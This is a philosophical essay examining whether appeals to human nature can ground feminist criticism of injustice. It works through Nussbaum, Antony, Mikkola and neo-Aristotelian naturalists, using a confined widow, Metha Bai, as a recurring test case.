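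Aristotle's condition gives Nussbaum better support. If Protarchus chose the mollusc's life, he would not be there to enjoy it. Whether that is true depends on what it takes for him to still exist. Protarchus was once a newborn baby who could not calculate or look back on past pleasures. The argument therefore fails as a claim about what a human organism can survive. It is much more plausible as a claim about which lives he could accept as his own, and most people would probably agree with Socrates about the mollusc. Nussbaum would be content with this, since she means the conclusion to be evaluative. But the argument's force then comes from what Protarchus cares about. Philebus, the most committed defender of pleasure in the dialogue, drops out of the discussion, and Nussbaum accepts that he is not being inconsistent. His silence doesn't count against her view, but she can't show that he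 is wrong by his own standards.

The argument is also limited when applied to justice, because even if it proved that Protarchus must value practical reason in his own life, it would not follow that he must value it in anyone else's. Metha Bai's relatives reason about honour and family, and may be proud of how well they do it. They would find it hard to claim that she cannot reason, since they threaten her with beatings, and a threat works only on someone who can weigh it. But they can admit that she is able to decide how to live and still deny that she has the right to. They use their own practical reason in taking this position, without contradicting themselves. For the argument to count against them, Nussbaum needs the further premise that whatever is essential to their lives as human beings is equally essential to hers.

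Another difficulty is that if human nature consists of what people most deeply believe about themselves, it could change as their beliefs do. A society that sincerely believed women should not deliberate might then seem to be right about its own women. Nussbaum can reply that she means beliefs that survive reflection, and that people can use some of their beliefs to criticise others. For instance, the relatives' respect for a man who makes up his own mind gives them a reason to reconsider their view of Metha Bai. It is hard to know in advance how far such reflection would take them.

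Williams answered Nussbaum in the volume where her essay appeared. He thought that what we know about human evolution suggests that human beings are "to some degree a mess", and that no form of life is likely to suit them completely. In his view, an account of human nature from the inside still has to be consistent with what people learn about themselves from the outside, and he saw little reason to expect that the things we value would fit together in one satisfying life. This counts against anyone who promises such harmony, but Nussbaum doesn't, and a government can protect the ten opportunities she lists even if no one could make full use of them all.

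### From human nature to human dignity

During the 1990s Nussbaum changed her mind about how to justify the list. Ball traces the change in *Martha Nussbaum, Essentialism, and Human Sexuality*. In 1990 she was still criticising Rawls for having too restricted an idea of the good. In 1993 she republished the 1992 essay in another journal with "universalism" in its title instead of "essentialism". In a paper first read in 1994 and published in 1998, she explicitly presented the capabilities as the object of an overlapping consensus, Rawls's term for agreement on political principles among people who support them for different moral or religious reasons. Elsewhere in 1998 she wrote that her view "is not grounded in any theory of the human being that goes beneath politics".

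Human dignity then took over much of the role that human nature had played. In *Human Dignity and Political Entitlements* (2008), Nussbaum holds that a society is minimally just only if all its citizens can reach a threshold level of the ten capabilities. Her idea of dignity still owes a lot to Aristotle. Kant connected dignity with reason, and Rawls followed him, but Nussbaum (2004), in *Beyond the Social Contract*, attributes dignity to a needy, sociable animal who also reasons. On this view, people form a society because they can't imagine being whole without shared ends and a shared life, not merely because they benefit from it.

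Nussbaum kept the list itself. In a paper on Sen, who declines to draw up a definitive one, she argues that a general appeal to freedom is too vague for a theory of justice, because some freedoms limit others and some are trivial or bad.

Nussbaum changed her justification for including entries on her list. In 1992 she could say that a life without play is not a good human life. She later says that citizens who disagree about the good life can all support the opportunity to play as a political entitlement, each for their own reasons. A nun who sees no value in sex can vote to protect other people's sexual choices, and no one has to be an Aristotelian to support the list. This is an advantage in a country with many religions.

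It also has drawbacks. The higher threshold once marked the beginning of a good human life, but now it marks what a decent society guarantees, which is a more modest claim. Nussbaum also gives up a shared explanation of what is wrong with the treatment of Metha Bai. A Hindu reformer and a secular socialist may agree that she is entitled to work, but under the political theory each must supply their own reason why. And the consensus includes only reasonable citizens, who are willing to treat one another as equals, so it excludes relatives who think that a widow is not their equal. Their dissent doesn't count against the list, but everyone else's support for the list gives them no reason to accept it. The early theory had much the same problem with people who did not share its values.

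Several readers doubt that Nussbaum has abandoned her earlier view. Kao, in *Feminism Embraces the Sewing Machine*, calls the approach neo-Aristotelian in its account of flourishing (living well as a human being) and Rawlsian in its justification. Johnson, in *Political Liberal or Comprehensive Capabilities*, questions whether the list is as free of metaphysics as Nussbaum says. Ball is not sure that her conception of the human being is as thin as Rawls's. He quotes a book from 2000, well after her change of position, in which she writes that planning one's life without concern for and reciprocity with others is behaving "in an incompletely human way". It is unclear which political principle would support that judgment of someone content to live alone.

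### The work that "human nature" still does

Neil Roughley, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on human nature, asks what the concept adds to Nussbaum's argument if ethical deliberation decides what belongs to it. We can test this by stating the argument without the concept. Nobody should have to live without the chance to earn a living and to decide how to live. The custom forces Metha Bai to live that way, so it wrongs her. The argument seems no weaker without human nature. Kallhoff (2017), in *Realistischer Humanismus*, even denies that Nussbaum is an ethical naturalist, whether of the scientific kind or of the neo-Aristotelian kind that starts from human abilities.

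Human nature cannot serve as independent evidence for Nussbaum's list of capabilities, since she uses her values to work out what human nature includes. She also does not need the concept to settle whom the list covers, because species membership would settle that and would include more people than her lowest threshold does.

It can still connect judgements that people would otherwise make separately. Nussbaum's method is to seek reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they fit. Someone may be sure that it is wrong to starve a prisoner, keep a child from school or lock up a widow, without seeing what these wrongs have in common. The idea that each victim loses something a human life needs would link them. A principle that fits many firm judgements gains some support from them, much as a hypothesis gains support from data it explains.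 The support is only as good as the judgements, and Metha Bai's relatives don't share all of them.

The concept also limits what people can put on the list. A professor reflecting on what matters in her own life might list tenure and a quiet office, but she would have to remove both if she asked what a life must contain for people anywhere to recognise it as fully human. The list also depends on ordinary facts. Humans need food, spend years as helpless children and eventually die, and a list for creatures who did none of these things would be very different. Such facts explain why food and care are among the things worth arguing about, but they don't show that anyone has a claim to them.

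Metha Bai's relatives already know that she is a human being. A critic who tells them so is asking them to consider what they could not bear to lose from their own lives, and what reason they have for denying it to her.

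## Whether shared human traits can carry norms: Antony and Mikkola

Louise Antony doubts that an appeal to human nature could reach people like Metha Bai's relatives. Antony is a philosopher of mind who also writes on feminism, and she made her case in *Natures and Norms* (2000), an essay for a symposium on Nussbaum's work in the journal *Ethics*. Her target was humanist feminism, the view that sexist injustice wrongs women as human beings. Mikkola (2011), in *Dehumanization*, sums up the argument before answering it. With its assumptions written out, it goes roughly like this:

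1. Humanist feminism needs a definition of "human being" that supplies moral norms, and these norms must have some force for people who don't already accept them.
2. The definition can appeal either to traits that all human beings share or to value judgements about what matters in a human life.
3. The traits that all human beings share are biological or psychological.
4. Traits of this kind have no moral import by themselves.
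5. A definition that rests on value judgements convinces only people who already share those values.
6. So humanist feminism can't have the definition it needs.

Premise 3 may overstate how much humans share, since some philosophers of biology doubt that any trait is common to all humans, but the argument doesn't depend on whether such traits exist. Premise 4 applies the is-ought gap to whatever traits humans have, and so rules out deriving a moral premise from the biology.

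Premise 5 is about persuasion, but a version of it is about justification. As with Nussbaum's list, a definition based on someone's values can't be evidence for those values, however open-minded her audience is.

Two years earlier, in *"Human Nature" and Its Role in Feminist Theory* (1998), Antony had discussed why feminists distrust theories of human nature. *From Human Nature to Moral Philosophy*, which cites her essay, describes the worry that people single out as human whichever traits serve the privileged, or just the traits most familiar to themselves, and that this has helped to justify slavery. Antony still thought that feminists could gain from a theory of human nature. It could help them explain how patriarchy damages women and describe better relationships that human beings could sustain.

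Facts about the species can help show which relationships are sustainable, because some arrangements require more of people than they can keep up. It is harder to use these facts to establish what counts as damage. A feminist who says that a beating damages a girl is making a value judgement, and by Antony's 2000 argument she can't have derived it from biology.

### Nussbaum's reply

In *Aristotle, Politics, and Human Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2000) answered Antony and three other critics in the same symposium. Knoll reports that she still held that human nature is an internal and evaluative concept, both for Aristotle and for her. *Human Nature and Human Capabilities* quotes an earlier statement that we find out what belongs to human nature by looking at the evaluative beliefs of "the many and the wise".

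Although this reply seems at first to deny premise 3 by including judgements about what matters among the things human beings share, premise 4 applies to those judgements as it does to any other shared trait. If everyone makes a certain judgement, that is a psychological fact, which an observer could record while still asking whether everyone is right. The reply is stronger against premise 5. If people everywhere would, on reflection, value being able to plan their own lives, a definition that rests on this value would still convince only those who share it, but that group would include everyone.

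Much then depends on whether people share these values, and Knoll doubts that Nussbaum showed they do. He argues that her first list came from Aristotle's catalogue of virtues, not from the myths of many times and places, as she said. For Aristotle, each virtue is the right way to behave in some area of life that everyone has to deal with. Everyone fears death and serious harm, for instance, and courage is the right way to respond to that fear. A list drawn up this way could still be universal, but only as a list of areas of life. Metha Bai and her relatives, for example, all have to deal with hunger and family, but they disagree about how.

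Like Antony, Knoll also rejects Nussbaum's reading of Aristotle. Knoll says that when Aristotle calls human beings political animals, he is relying on a definition from his *History of Animals* that also counts bees and ants as political. If Aristotle did draw norms from zoology, premise 4 is a problem for him, but Nussbaum can keep her own view without appealing to his authority.

In one place, though, Nussbaum herself seems to draw norms from nature. Her 1988 paper distinguishes three levels of capability. A basic capability is a natural potential, such as a baby's potential to learn to speak. An internal capability is what education and experience make of that potential. A combined capability is an internal capability plus outside conditions that allow its use. Metha Bai has the internal capability to work but not the combined one, because her relatives will beat her if she goes out. Nussbaum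 says basic capabilities "give rise to a claim because they are there", which seems to flatly deny premise 4.

Knoll thinks this invites the charge of a naturalistic fallacy, and he expects Nussbaum to answer that her statements about human potential are evaluative. That is probably her best answer, because babies also have the potential to become bullies, and nobody thinks this gives them a claim to help in developing it. The existence of a potential is therefore not enough to show that it deserves support. If a value judgement is what determines which potentials do, Nussbaum again has to show that people share that judgement.

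By 2000 she had another reply, because a list justified by an overlapping consensus does not depend on any definition of a human being. She could accept everything Antony says about definitions and still reject premise 1.

Harvey's *Nature, Feminism, and Flourishing* (2016) defends the evaluative approach more modestly. She argues that a normative conception of human nature makes explicit the reasons someone has for a particular vision of living well, and that feminists who condemn oppression for preventing such a life should state the conception they assume. She leaves open how anyone could justify that conception objectively. On this view, premise 5 may be true, but it asks too much of a definition. If Metha Bai's relatives had to say what kind of human life they think a widow should have, and why a widower may have a different one, a critic would at least know what to argue against.

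### Putting the norms into "dehumanization"

Mikkola rejects premise 1. She accepts premises 4 and 5, but she thinks feminists can do without norms from a definition of "human being".

On the Blog of the APA in 2025, Mikkola asks feminist theory to do much what Antony wanted in 1998. It should explain how and why patriarchy damages women, and support both criticism of patriarchy and a vision of something better. Many feminists have tried to do this with an account of what a woman is, and Mikkola thinks they have reached an impasse. In her view, being designated a woman by others helps explain why someone faces a barrier, but not why the barrier wrongs her. Metha Bai's sex and caste explain why the custom applies to her, but if it confined younger sons with the same risk of starvation, it would wrong them too. Mikkola therefore counts trans people and some men among those whom patriarchy can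 wrong.

Her account of who is human is thin. David Livingstone Smith, in *The Wrong of Injustice*, a review that shares its title with Mikkola's 2016 book, explains that being human is for her just belonging to a biological kind, which includes *Homo sapiens* and perhaps some others. No one has to reason well, or at all, to belong. Norms come in only with her definition of dehumanization. An act or treatment dehumanizes someone if and only if it meets all of these conditions:

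- It sets back at least one of her legitimate human interests.
- The setback is indefensible.
- The setback is a moral injury.

Mikkola means welfare interests, the philosopher Joel Feinberg's term for what people need in order to pursue almost any aim, such as health, a minimal income and some freedom from interference. For example, a widow who wants to raise goats and one who wants to become a nun both need food. The word "legitimate" excludes interests that nobody has a claim to advance. Abolition therefore doesn't dehumanize a slave owner, even if he has a large financial interest in keeping his slaves.

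A setback is indefensible if it has no adequate justification. Quarantine stops people earning a living and seeing their families, but a health authority can defend it if the disease is dangerous enough.

Smith defines a moral injury as damage to the realization and acknowledgement of a person's value. The idea goes back to Jean Hampton, who thought that some acts convey that the victim is worth less than the person who harms her. A landlord who evicts a family because of their race conveys this. A driver who breaks a pedestrian's leg while looking at his phone has no defence, but arguably he expresses nothing about her worth. Smith notes that an act can also be a moral injury without being dehumanizing, because it may be defensible or may harm no legitimate interest. A contemptuous remark that its target laughs off might be an example.

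The University of Oxford's *Book launch and discussion* describes dehumanization in Mikkola's sense as, roughly, a violation of legitimate human interests "rather than" of human dignity or worth. The two can't be entirely separate, because the definition of moral injury mentions a person's value. Perhaps the point is that an attacker can't reduce a person's worth, but can prevent her from living in a way that fits her worth and can treat her as if she had none.

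### Why attackers must know what their victims need

To reach this definition, Mikkola takes rape as a clear example of dehumanizing treatment, asks which features make it dehumanizing, and builds a general account from them. She thinks people can judge rape to be dehumanizing before they have any definition of a human being.

Much of Mikkola's discussion concerns soldiers who used rape as a weapon in the Democratic Republic of Congo. She argues that such men often "do not appear to use their victims for sexual ends" but to fight a war. On her account, the attack is meant to serve the war by destroying what the woman needs to carry out her plans and aspirations. The attackers must therefore see her as someone who has plans and needs. If they thought of her as a mere thing, they would have no more reason to expect results from raping her than from smashing a chair.

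This conclusion is surprising because psychologists usually use "dehumanization" for a way of thinking about people. Smith uses it for conceiving of others as subhuman creatures, and he says that most social psychologists use it for seeing others as less human than oneself. Mikkola uses it for what people do to one another, and she thinks the attack works partly because the attackers recognize their victims' interests. Smith thinks that dehumanization in the psychological sense has often helped to cause dehumanization in Mikkola's sense, but that people can, and usually do, dehumanize others in her sense without thinking of them as less than human.

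Mikkola overstates the point when she says, on the blog, that to set back someone's welfare interests "one must recognize the other as having those interests". A mining company can poison a river without anyone on its staff thinking about the people who drink from it downstream. Those people still fall ill, and the company's indifference seems to be part of the wrong. The argument from the war supports a narrower claim, that anyone who deliberately attacks a person's interests must know that she has them. This covers the soldiers and also Metha Bai's relatives, who could not threaten her with a beating unless they knew that she minds being hurt.

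It also supports premise 4. The soldiers know what their victims need as well as any aid worker does, and they use this knowledge to hurt them. If recognising someone's human interests were enough to give a person moral reasons he accepts, these attacks would be hard to explain. The attackers can't plead ignorance of their victims' humanity, but the claim that they ought to respect it needs a basis other than recognition.

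Smith has a separate objection to how Mikkola uses this case. Mikkola argues that since these soldiers have other ends, rape isn't wrong because it treats women as sexual objects, but for some other reason. But she also says in a footnote that rape is non-consensual sex. Smith asks whether a sexual act can have a non-sexual motive. If it can, wartime rape may still treat the victim as a sexual object, in which case it isn't a counterexample to the view Mikkola rejects. If it can't, wartime rape isn't rape by Mikkola's own definition, and we can't learn from it why rape is wrong.

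A sexual act can surely have a non-sexual motive, so the case doesn't establish all that Mikkola wants it to. Smith reports a stronger argument of hers, that treating someone as an object isn't always morally objectionable, whereas dehumanizing someone always is. A painter may treat a model as a collection of shapes, with the model's consent and without harm. If she is right, calling rape objectifying doesn't by itself explain what is wrong with it, even where objectification is plainly part of it.

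### Whether the definition says more than "wrong"

In *The Wrong of Injustice*, his review of Mikkola's book, the legal philosopher John Gardner doubts that she can put off defining "human being". The features that make an act dehumanizing are presumably bound up with the features that make someone human, so an account of dehumanization will lead back to the question it was supposed to avoid. He also suspects that the word "dehumanize" adds little. To treat someone as if she weren't human seems to mean treating her as no human being should be treated, so "don't dehumanize me" means roughly "treat me right". He says readers would hardly notice if Mikkola's definition were presented as a definition of "in breach of a moral right".

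Mikkola answers that she isn't trying to explain all wrongdoing, only the kind at the core of social injustice. *The Wrong of Injustice* (Gillespie 2017), another review of the book, names its three main forms as oppression, domination and discrimination. Mikkola says in the book that this kind of wrongdoing is distinctive because it wrongs everyone alike as human beings. Gardner can't tell whether she means that any man who rapes a woman wrongs her as a human being, or that he wrongs every one of us. Gardner finds the second claim startling, because it makes it hard to say how the man wrongs his victim in a way that he doesn't wrong the rest of humanity. The first, weaker claim is more believable and is all that humanist feminism needs, but it also applies to an ordinary mugging.

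She narrows the class further by requiring that the violation involve false or unjustified beliefs about some marker of social identity, such as sex or race. Gardner thinks she argues too little for this criterion, and suspects she chose it to fit wrongs she had already decided to call social injustices. The criterion does separate most muggings from racist evictions. It would easily apply to Metha Bai's case if her relatives believed that widows are incapable of paid work, because that belief is false. But the custom may rest on the belief that a woman of her caste ought not to work outside the home, whatever she can do, and a critic who calls that belief unjustified has already taken a side in the moral dispute.

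In a longer version of his review, Gardner also objects to the biological part of Mikkola's account, pointing out that value-free criteria can still have consequences for values. A foetus seems to belong to the same biological kind as its mother. If so, someone could call it dehumanizing to dispose of foetal tissue with ordinary clinical waste, and an account meant to serve feminism could be used against women's reproductive rights. Mikkola says that such concerns don't bear on her argument.

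Mikkola could have added that her definition also requires a setback to interests, and many philosophers deny that an early foetus has interests. This reply is reasonable, but it gives most of the moral weight to having interests, which cows have too. Mikkola can say that she is explaining injustice among human beings and leaving the treatment of animals to others. But then species membership only limits her subject and doesn't explain why an act within those limits is wrong.

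Gardner also wonders why she never considers social criteria for being human, when feminists have written so much about social criteria for being a woman. Killmister's *A Metaphysics of Dehumanization* (2023) treats the human as a social kind and offers this account as a supplement to existing ones, including Mikkola's. A social account could help to describe how communities deny a status to people who everyone agrees are biologically human. It would be risky as the only basis for criticism, because Metha Bai's standing would then depend on the community that confines her.

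### Whether the values come back

Antony could now object that Mikkola's definition of dehumanization, like an evaluative definition of "human being", would convince only people who share its values, because it too contains evaluative words. One way to test this objection is to replace each of those words with something factual and see whether the definition still works.

"Legitimate" is the easiest to replace. If legitimate interests are welfare interests, meaning what people need for almost any plan, then researchers can find out a good deal about which interests qualify. People would disagree about borderline cases, such as how much freedom or income a person needs, but food and safety are clearly included. Metha Bai's relatives could accept this, since they don't deny that she needs to eat.

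Nothing similar works for "indefensible". The word has to mean that no one has a good enough reason for the treatment, and deciding what counts as good enough is a moral judgement. Her relatives would say that family honour is a good enough reason. The word can't mean that nobody defends the treatment, because people defend almost every custom, and her relatives defend this one. It also can't mean that the victim rejects the defence, since a murderer may reject every argument for his imprisonment.

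"Moral injury" depends on values even more obviously, because only someone who thinks that a person has a value can say that an act fails to acknowledge it. To persuade the relatives that their custom is a moral injury, a critic would have to convince them that Metha Bai's value entitles her to decide whether to work. The relatives might answer that the custom honours widows by protecting them.

So the evaluative content returns, as it had to given premise 4, because a definition built only from facts could not have condemned anything. This is a failure for anyone who hoped Mikkola would convince people without relying on moral premises, but it is less clear that she ever promised to. Gardner quotes her as saying only that she does not rely on any controversial evaluative understanding of humanity. She could avoid that and still rely on evaluative claims about how to treat human beings.

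The best defence of Mikkola is that her account keeps values out of the definition of "human being", where they can exclude people, as Nussbaum's lowest threshold may do. In Mikkola's account, biology determines who is human, and value judgements apply only to how others treat them. Metha Bai's relatives therefore can't escape criticism by disputing what kind of creature she is. They have to defend what they do to her.

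Another advantage of Mikkola's method is that it begins with a case people already condemn, so it doesn't ask anyone to accept a list of human goods in advance. Someone who agrees that soldiers wrong the women they rape can be asked what makes it wrong, and then whether the same features occur elsewhere. If they do, he has to change his view of the other case or point to a difference. Defenders of Nussbaum could use the same method, but they would gain less from it if they first insisted on a definition.

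The method is weaker than it looks, because people can agree about a case but disagree about which of its features matter. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 forbids rape in war as an attack on women's honour. Metha Bai's relatives might condemn the soldiers for that reason, and conclude that a family should guard its widows' honour more closely. A critic can then ask about a woman whose whole family has died, leaving no relatives for the soldiers to dishonour. If Metha Bai's relatives agree that the soldiers wrong her too, they have accepted that she has interests of her own which others must not attack. But they can still deny that those interests include going out to work.

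## Standards drawn from the human life form

Antony's argument assumes that a definition of "human being" must rest either on traits that humans share or on somebody's values. Neo-Aristotelian philosophers think this leaves out a familiar kind of statement. A vet who says that a cat is lame is comparing it with how cats live, and her judgment rests on neither a survey of cats nor her own preferences. These philosophers call a creature's characteristic way of living its life form, and they hold that a true description of a life form already contains standards for creatures of that kind. Michael Thompson worked out the logic of such descriptions, Philippa Foot applied it to morality in *Natural Goodness* (2001), and Rosalind Hursthouse spelled out standards for social animals in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). If the approach works for humans, critics of the custom that confines Metha Bai can find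 their moral premise in a description of human life instead of having to add it.

### Why a three-legged cat refutes nothing

Thompson's *The Representation of Life*, first published in 1995, examines sentences from field guides and nature documentaries, such as "The domestic cat has four legs" and "The yellow finch breeds in spring". He calls the thoughts they express natural-historical judgements. A field guide's "Four legs. Black fur. Nocturnal" reads a little like an FBI wanted poster, except that it describes a kind of animal rather than one individual. If the bobcat cubs in a documentary die halfway through filming, the film-maker can switch to another litter without deceiving anyone, because the film is about bobcats in general.

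Tibbles, a cat with three legs, is not a counterexample to "the cat has four legs." A natural-historical judgement like this one can be true even if most members of the species don't fit it. The mayfly breeds shortly before it dies, although most mayflies die long before they breed. Natural-historical judgements also combine in a way that claims about majorities don't. If the cat has four legs and the cat has two eyes, then the cat has four legs and two eyes. But if most people in a town are over forty and most own a dog, it doesn't follow that most are dog owners over forty. One could combine enough judgements about cats to produce a true description of "the cat" that fits no cat that ever lived.

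The sentence also doesn't mean that cats have four legs under normal conditions. "Water is a liquid" assumes conditions that are normal for us, but being ice or steam is just as normal for water itself. If bobcats breed only at certain altitudes, by contrast, that is a further fact about bobcats. The judgements also don't describe what happens when nothing interferes. A newborn bobcat will die if its mother leaves it alone, yet nobody thinks that her nursing interferes with its development. We have to know how bobcats live before we can know what counts as interference.

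Thompson then defines natural defect by a rule of inference:

1. The S is F.
2. This S is not F.
3. So this S is defective in that it is not F.

He contrasts this with a rule that counts anything as odd if it differs from most of its kind. Under that rule, Tibbles's owner could fairly ask what other cats have to do with hers. Thompson thinks she can't dismiss the life form so easily, because we rely on it even to describe what an individual is doing. The same process, cell division, is reproduction in a bacterium but growth or maintenance in a human body.

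On Thompson's view, "The cat has four legs" is a plain fact with no hidden "ought", yet it gives us a standard by which a three-legged cat is defective. This avoids the is-ought gap because "defective" just means failing to fit such a description of the animal's kind, so the conclusion adds nothing to the premises. But if the word means only that, it is unclear how much criticism it can express.

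### From lameness to injustice

Foot treats practical reason, the ability to act for reasons, as a faculty like sight or memory. Whether a faculty is sound depends on the kind of creature that has it. A cat that can't see when a tomato ripens has nothing wrong with its eyes, but a person who can't may be colour-blind. Foot thinks there is likewise a sound way for humans to reason about what to do, which includes acting on considerations of justice and benevolence even when they conflict with one's other aims, and that someone who sees no reason to be just has a defect of the will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her as saying she means this comparison with plants and animals "quite seriously".

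In an appendix, Thompson separates three claims that he thinks Foot tends to run together:

- There could be a life form whose members characteristically act on reasons that go beyond getting what they already want.
- Human beings have such a life form.
- For human beings, those reasons include justice and benevolence.

A person can accept the first two claims and reject the last. Thompson mentions Callicles, who thinks in Plato's *Gorgias* that the strong should take what they can. Lott says in *Does Human Nature Conflict with Itself?* that Foot saw Nietzsche similarly, as someone who shared her framework but had a very different idea of the virtues. Metha Bai's relatives could also share that framework.

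On Hursthouse's account, an organism is a good specimen if its parts and operations suit it to survive and to continue its species. In social animals, they should also serve characteristic pleasure and freedom from pain, and the good functioning of the group. She accepts the odd consequences that a male polar bear is defective if it protects its young, and that a male cheetah cannot be faulted for leaving his pregnant mate to hunt alone.

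Hursthouse thinks humans differ from other animals because they can ask whether they should do what is usual. A man who leaves all the work to his pregnant wife can't defend himself by saying that males of his species do that. In her view, the characteristic human way of acting is to do what one correctly sees reason to do. The four ends limit which character traits can be virtues. For example, she doubts that a benevolence with no preference for one's own family is a virtue, because people who had it might stop fostering those ends.

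Alasdair MacIntyre also puts reason at the centre. In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), he argues that human flourishing means becoming an independent practical reasoner, which people can do only with others' help, in local networks of care. Metha Bai's community presumably helped her learn to reason, and it now forbids her to act on her conclusions. By MacIntyre's standard she has grounds for complaint against it, but she has to complain to the people she depends on.

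Hursthouse relies heavily on the word "correctly". Suppose Metha Bai had given up trying to leave, so the relatives never hit her, and they brought her plenty of food. The custom might then satisfy all four ends. She could still have good reason to work, but the ends don't establish that she does. The encyclopedia raises the same doubt about whether the flourishing of the species determines what people have reason to do.

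### Evolution and the authority of nature

Evolutionary biology has no concept of a privileged form that members of a species ought to reach. In *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection*, Moosavi distinguishes two kinds of evolutionary objection, one to the idea of human nature and the other to the idea of purposes in nature.

Hursthouse answers the attack on the idea of human nature by pointing to other life sciences. Someone who studies animal behaviour can describe how wolves live and notice that one is ailing without a theory of what makes it a wolf. She adds that ethics concerns humans as they are now and have been for a few thousand years, though they may not stay this way much longer. This seems reasonable, but it means that what counts as living well could change as humans do.

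Thompson (2007) gives a more ambitious answer in *Apprehending Human Form*, arguing against an "exaggerated empiricism" about how we know the human life form. On his view, people rely on the idea of a human life form whenever they think of themselves as breathing or in pain, so they don't need to get it from biology and biology can't take it away. Lewens, in *Species natures*, accepts that people can't describe organisms without this idea but denies that life forms are real. He suggests that people project them onto the world, and psychologists have found that people readily credit species with hidden essences. He also thinks that the facts leave open which claims about a life form are true. This is a serious problem for claims about the proper place of widows, though hardly one for claims about cats' legs.

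Lenman (2005) attacks the appeal to purposes in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*. He thinks that after Darwin, saying what an organ is for is shorthand for an account of blind selection, and he finds it extraordinary that *Natural Goodness* never mentions Darwin. Thompson can reply that "The heart beats in order to circulate the blood" describes how parts of an animal's life depend on one another today, not what happened in the past, and that it was true before anyone knew about natural selection.

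Lenman also objects that, even if that is right, calling something a defective specimen only classifies it. Kudzu is an invasive plant that no sensible person wants to see thrive. We can call a healthy one a good kudzu, but we would lose nothing by saying only that it will live long and spread. A male polar bear that began to care for its cubs would be unusual, and "defective" might be the technical term, but nothing would really be wrong. Lenman says that a greenhouse contains healthy and sickly plants but no reasons, unless there is a person in it.

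John McDowell answers that once animals have reason, they can step back from their nature and question it, so nature loses its authority over them and virtue takes its place. Lenman replies that this doesn't solve the puzzle, because he can't see that nature ever had any authority over the bear.

Lenman seems right about plants and bears. If there is nothing wrong with a caring polar bear, morality can't get its force from resembling zoology. But Thompson doesn't claim that it does. He says we know from the inside that justice gives people reasons, rather than learning it from a close study of human life. Human beings generally take justice to give them reasons, and on his view this is part of what makes it so. He concludes that our confidence in justice must at a certain level be "groundless".

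That leaves little to say to someone who lacks the confidence. Lenman imagines a gangster called Al, who doesn't care about anyone else. Foot can insist that Al has reason to be just, but Lenman doesn't think she explains what this means. He adds that Al is also a grave problem for anyone who follows Antony's advice to base the values we recommend on what the other person already cares about. Metha Bai's relatives are easier to argue with than Al because they care about many things, including their family. Woodcock (2018), in *Aristotelian Naturalism vs. Mutants, Aliens, and the Great Red Dragon*, raises a related worry about whom Foot's standards bind. He thinks her defenders can answer his cases of mutants and aliens, but only in ways that commit them to an unwelcome result about the dragon.

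### Whether the account licenses male dominance

The human life form, understood as how humans characteristically live, can't be determined by counting societies. Most mayflies never breed, yet breeding is part of how the mayfly lives. This answers the simplest version of the worry that, because men have dominated women in a great many societies, the human life form includes male dominance and a woman who resists it is a defective human being.

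Lott adds that a widespread tendency isn't automatically a virtue. Humans tend towards aggression and infidelity, and evolution may explain why, but virtues are supposed to correct such tendencies. To call a trait a virtue, we have to judge it a good way for a human being to act. Lott uses this point to answer Williams's remark that humans are a mess, since a long record of misery may show only that people have often failed to live well. Lott does accept that the human form can't contain conflicting virtues, because a standard that counted the same trait as both an excellence and a defect would not measure anything.

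This is a good reply to the charge that the account approves of whatever is typical, but it makes the account thick. A biologist can find out how mayflies live without deciding what is admirable in a mayfly, but we can't describe the human life form without first deciding what is admirable in human beings. The human life form is therefore no more independent evidence for our values than Nussbaum's list was.

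The grammar of natural-historical judgements doesn't guarantee equality between the sexes either. One of Thompson's examples is that the mature female bobcat bears two to four cubs in the spring. The relatives could use the same form to say that the human female keeps to the house. Critics would need grounds other than the claim's form to show that it is false.

The problem that the philosopher Marilyn Friedman calls the benevolent patriarch strengthens this objection to Hursthouse. The patriarch makes all the decisions in his household, and he makes them kindly. His wife and children are healthy and fond of him, and they all get along. His character seems to serve all four of Hursthouse's ends. To say what is wrong, Hursthouse would have to argue that his wife has reason to run her own life and that he has reason to let her. That may well be true, but once again the four ends don't establish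 it.

### Learning from struggle

In *Humanism*, Ng (2021) accepts that such reasoning is circular but argues that the circularity is harmless. She argues that oppression wrongs people as human beings, drawing on Karl Marx and Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist who wrote about racism and colonial rule. Marx remarked that to know what is useful for a dog, one must study the nature of dogs, and Ng notes that Foot makes a similar argument against utilitarianism.

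Ng argues that we need some idea of the human life form to recognise a practice as oppressive, because we have to see the practice as an obstacle to living well. Ng also argues that this idea changes as people fight particular injustices and discover what they had left out of it. Widows who campaigned for the right to earn their food, for example, might come to think that they also lacked a say in how they lived, and persuade others that everyone needs one.

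An account that can change in this way is hard to accuse of positing a fixed essence. Marx distinguished human nature in general from human nature as each historical period modifies it. In every society people live by working on the natural world, but they do it differently on a feudal estate than in a cotton mill. Ng thinks the general description gives critics a context for assessing each arrangement. She also denies that it ranks humans above other animals. People can also thwart a dog's characteristic life, and recognizing this requires knowing how dogs live.

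Fanon rejected the humanism of Europeans who praised humanity while supporting colonial rule, but not humanism itself. He expected the struggle against colonialism to produce a new humanism, already "written into the objectives and methods of the struggle", and to end the division between colonisers and colonised. He thought the sense of inferiority that racism produced in Black people came first from economic conditions and then from absorbing racism's message, so they could not overcome it by changing their minds alone.

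The difficulty is that people also struggle for bad causes. A movement to keep widows indoors could claim to have discovered what human life requires. On Ng's reading, Fanon thought that a struggle is justified only if it leads to values that hold for everyone. This condition excludes a movement that wants freedom for men and obedience from widows, but only for people who already think the same basic values should apply to both. Ng's circle can therefore help such people correct their views, but it gives the relatives no reason to join them.

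Ng also replies to Kate Manne, who argues that people can fully recognise others as human and still treat them brutally, as rivals or usurpers. Mikkola made a similar point about soldiers who know exactly what their victims need. Ng answers that without an idea of human flourishing, Manne's account describes groups competing for position and can't explain why it is wrong to subordinate women. Ng is right that describing the competition doesn't show what is wrong with it. But the explanation may not require a view of human flourishing, since a principle of equality might be enough.

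### What feminists can take from these theories

Harvey examined whether Hursthouse, Nussbaum or Lisa Tessman could provide the basis for a feminist ethics of flourishing. She concluded that all three offer something of value but that each has a problem in how she treats human nature. Hursthouse's account faces the problem of the benevolent patriarch. Harvey thinks Nussbaum doesn't answer a major source of feminist distrust, the question of how anyone could know what human nature is. Harvey links this to the philosopher Alison Jaggar's criticism of how Nussbaum justifies her list.

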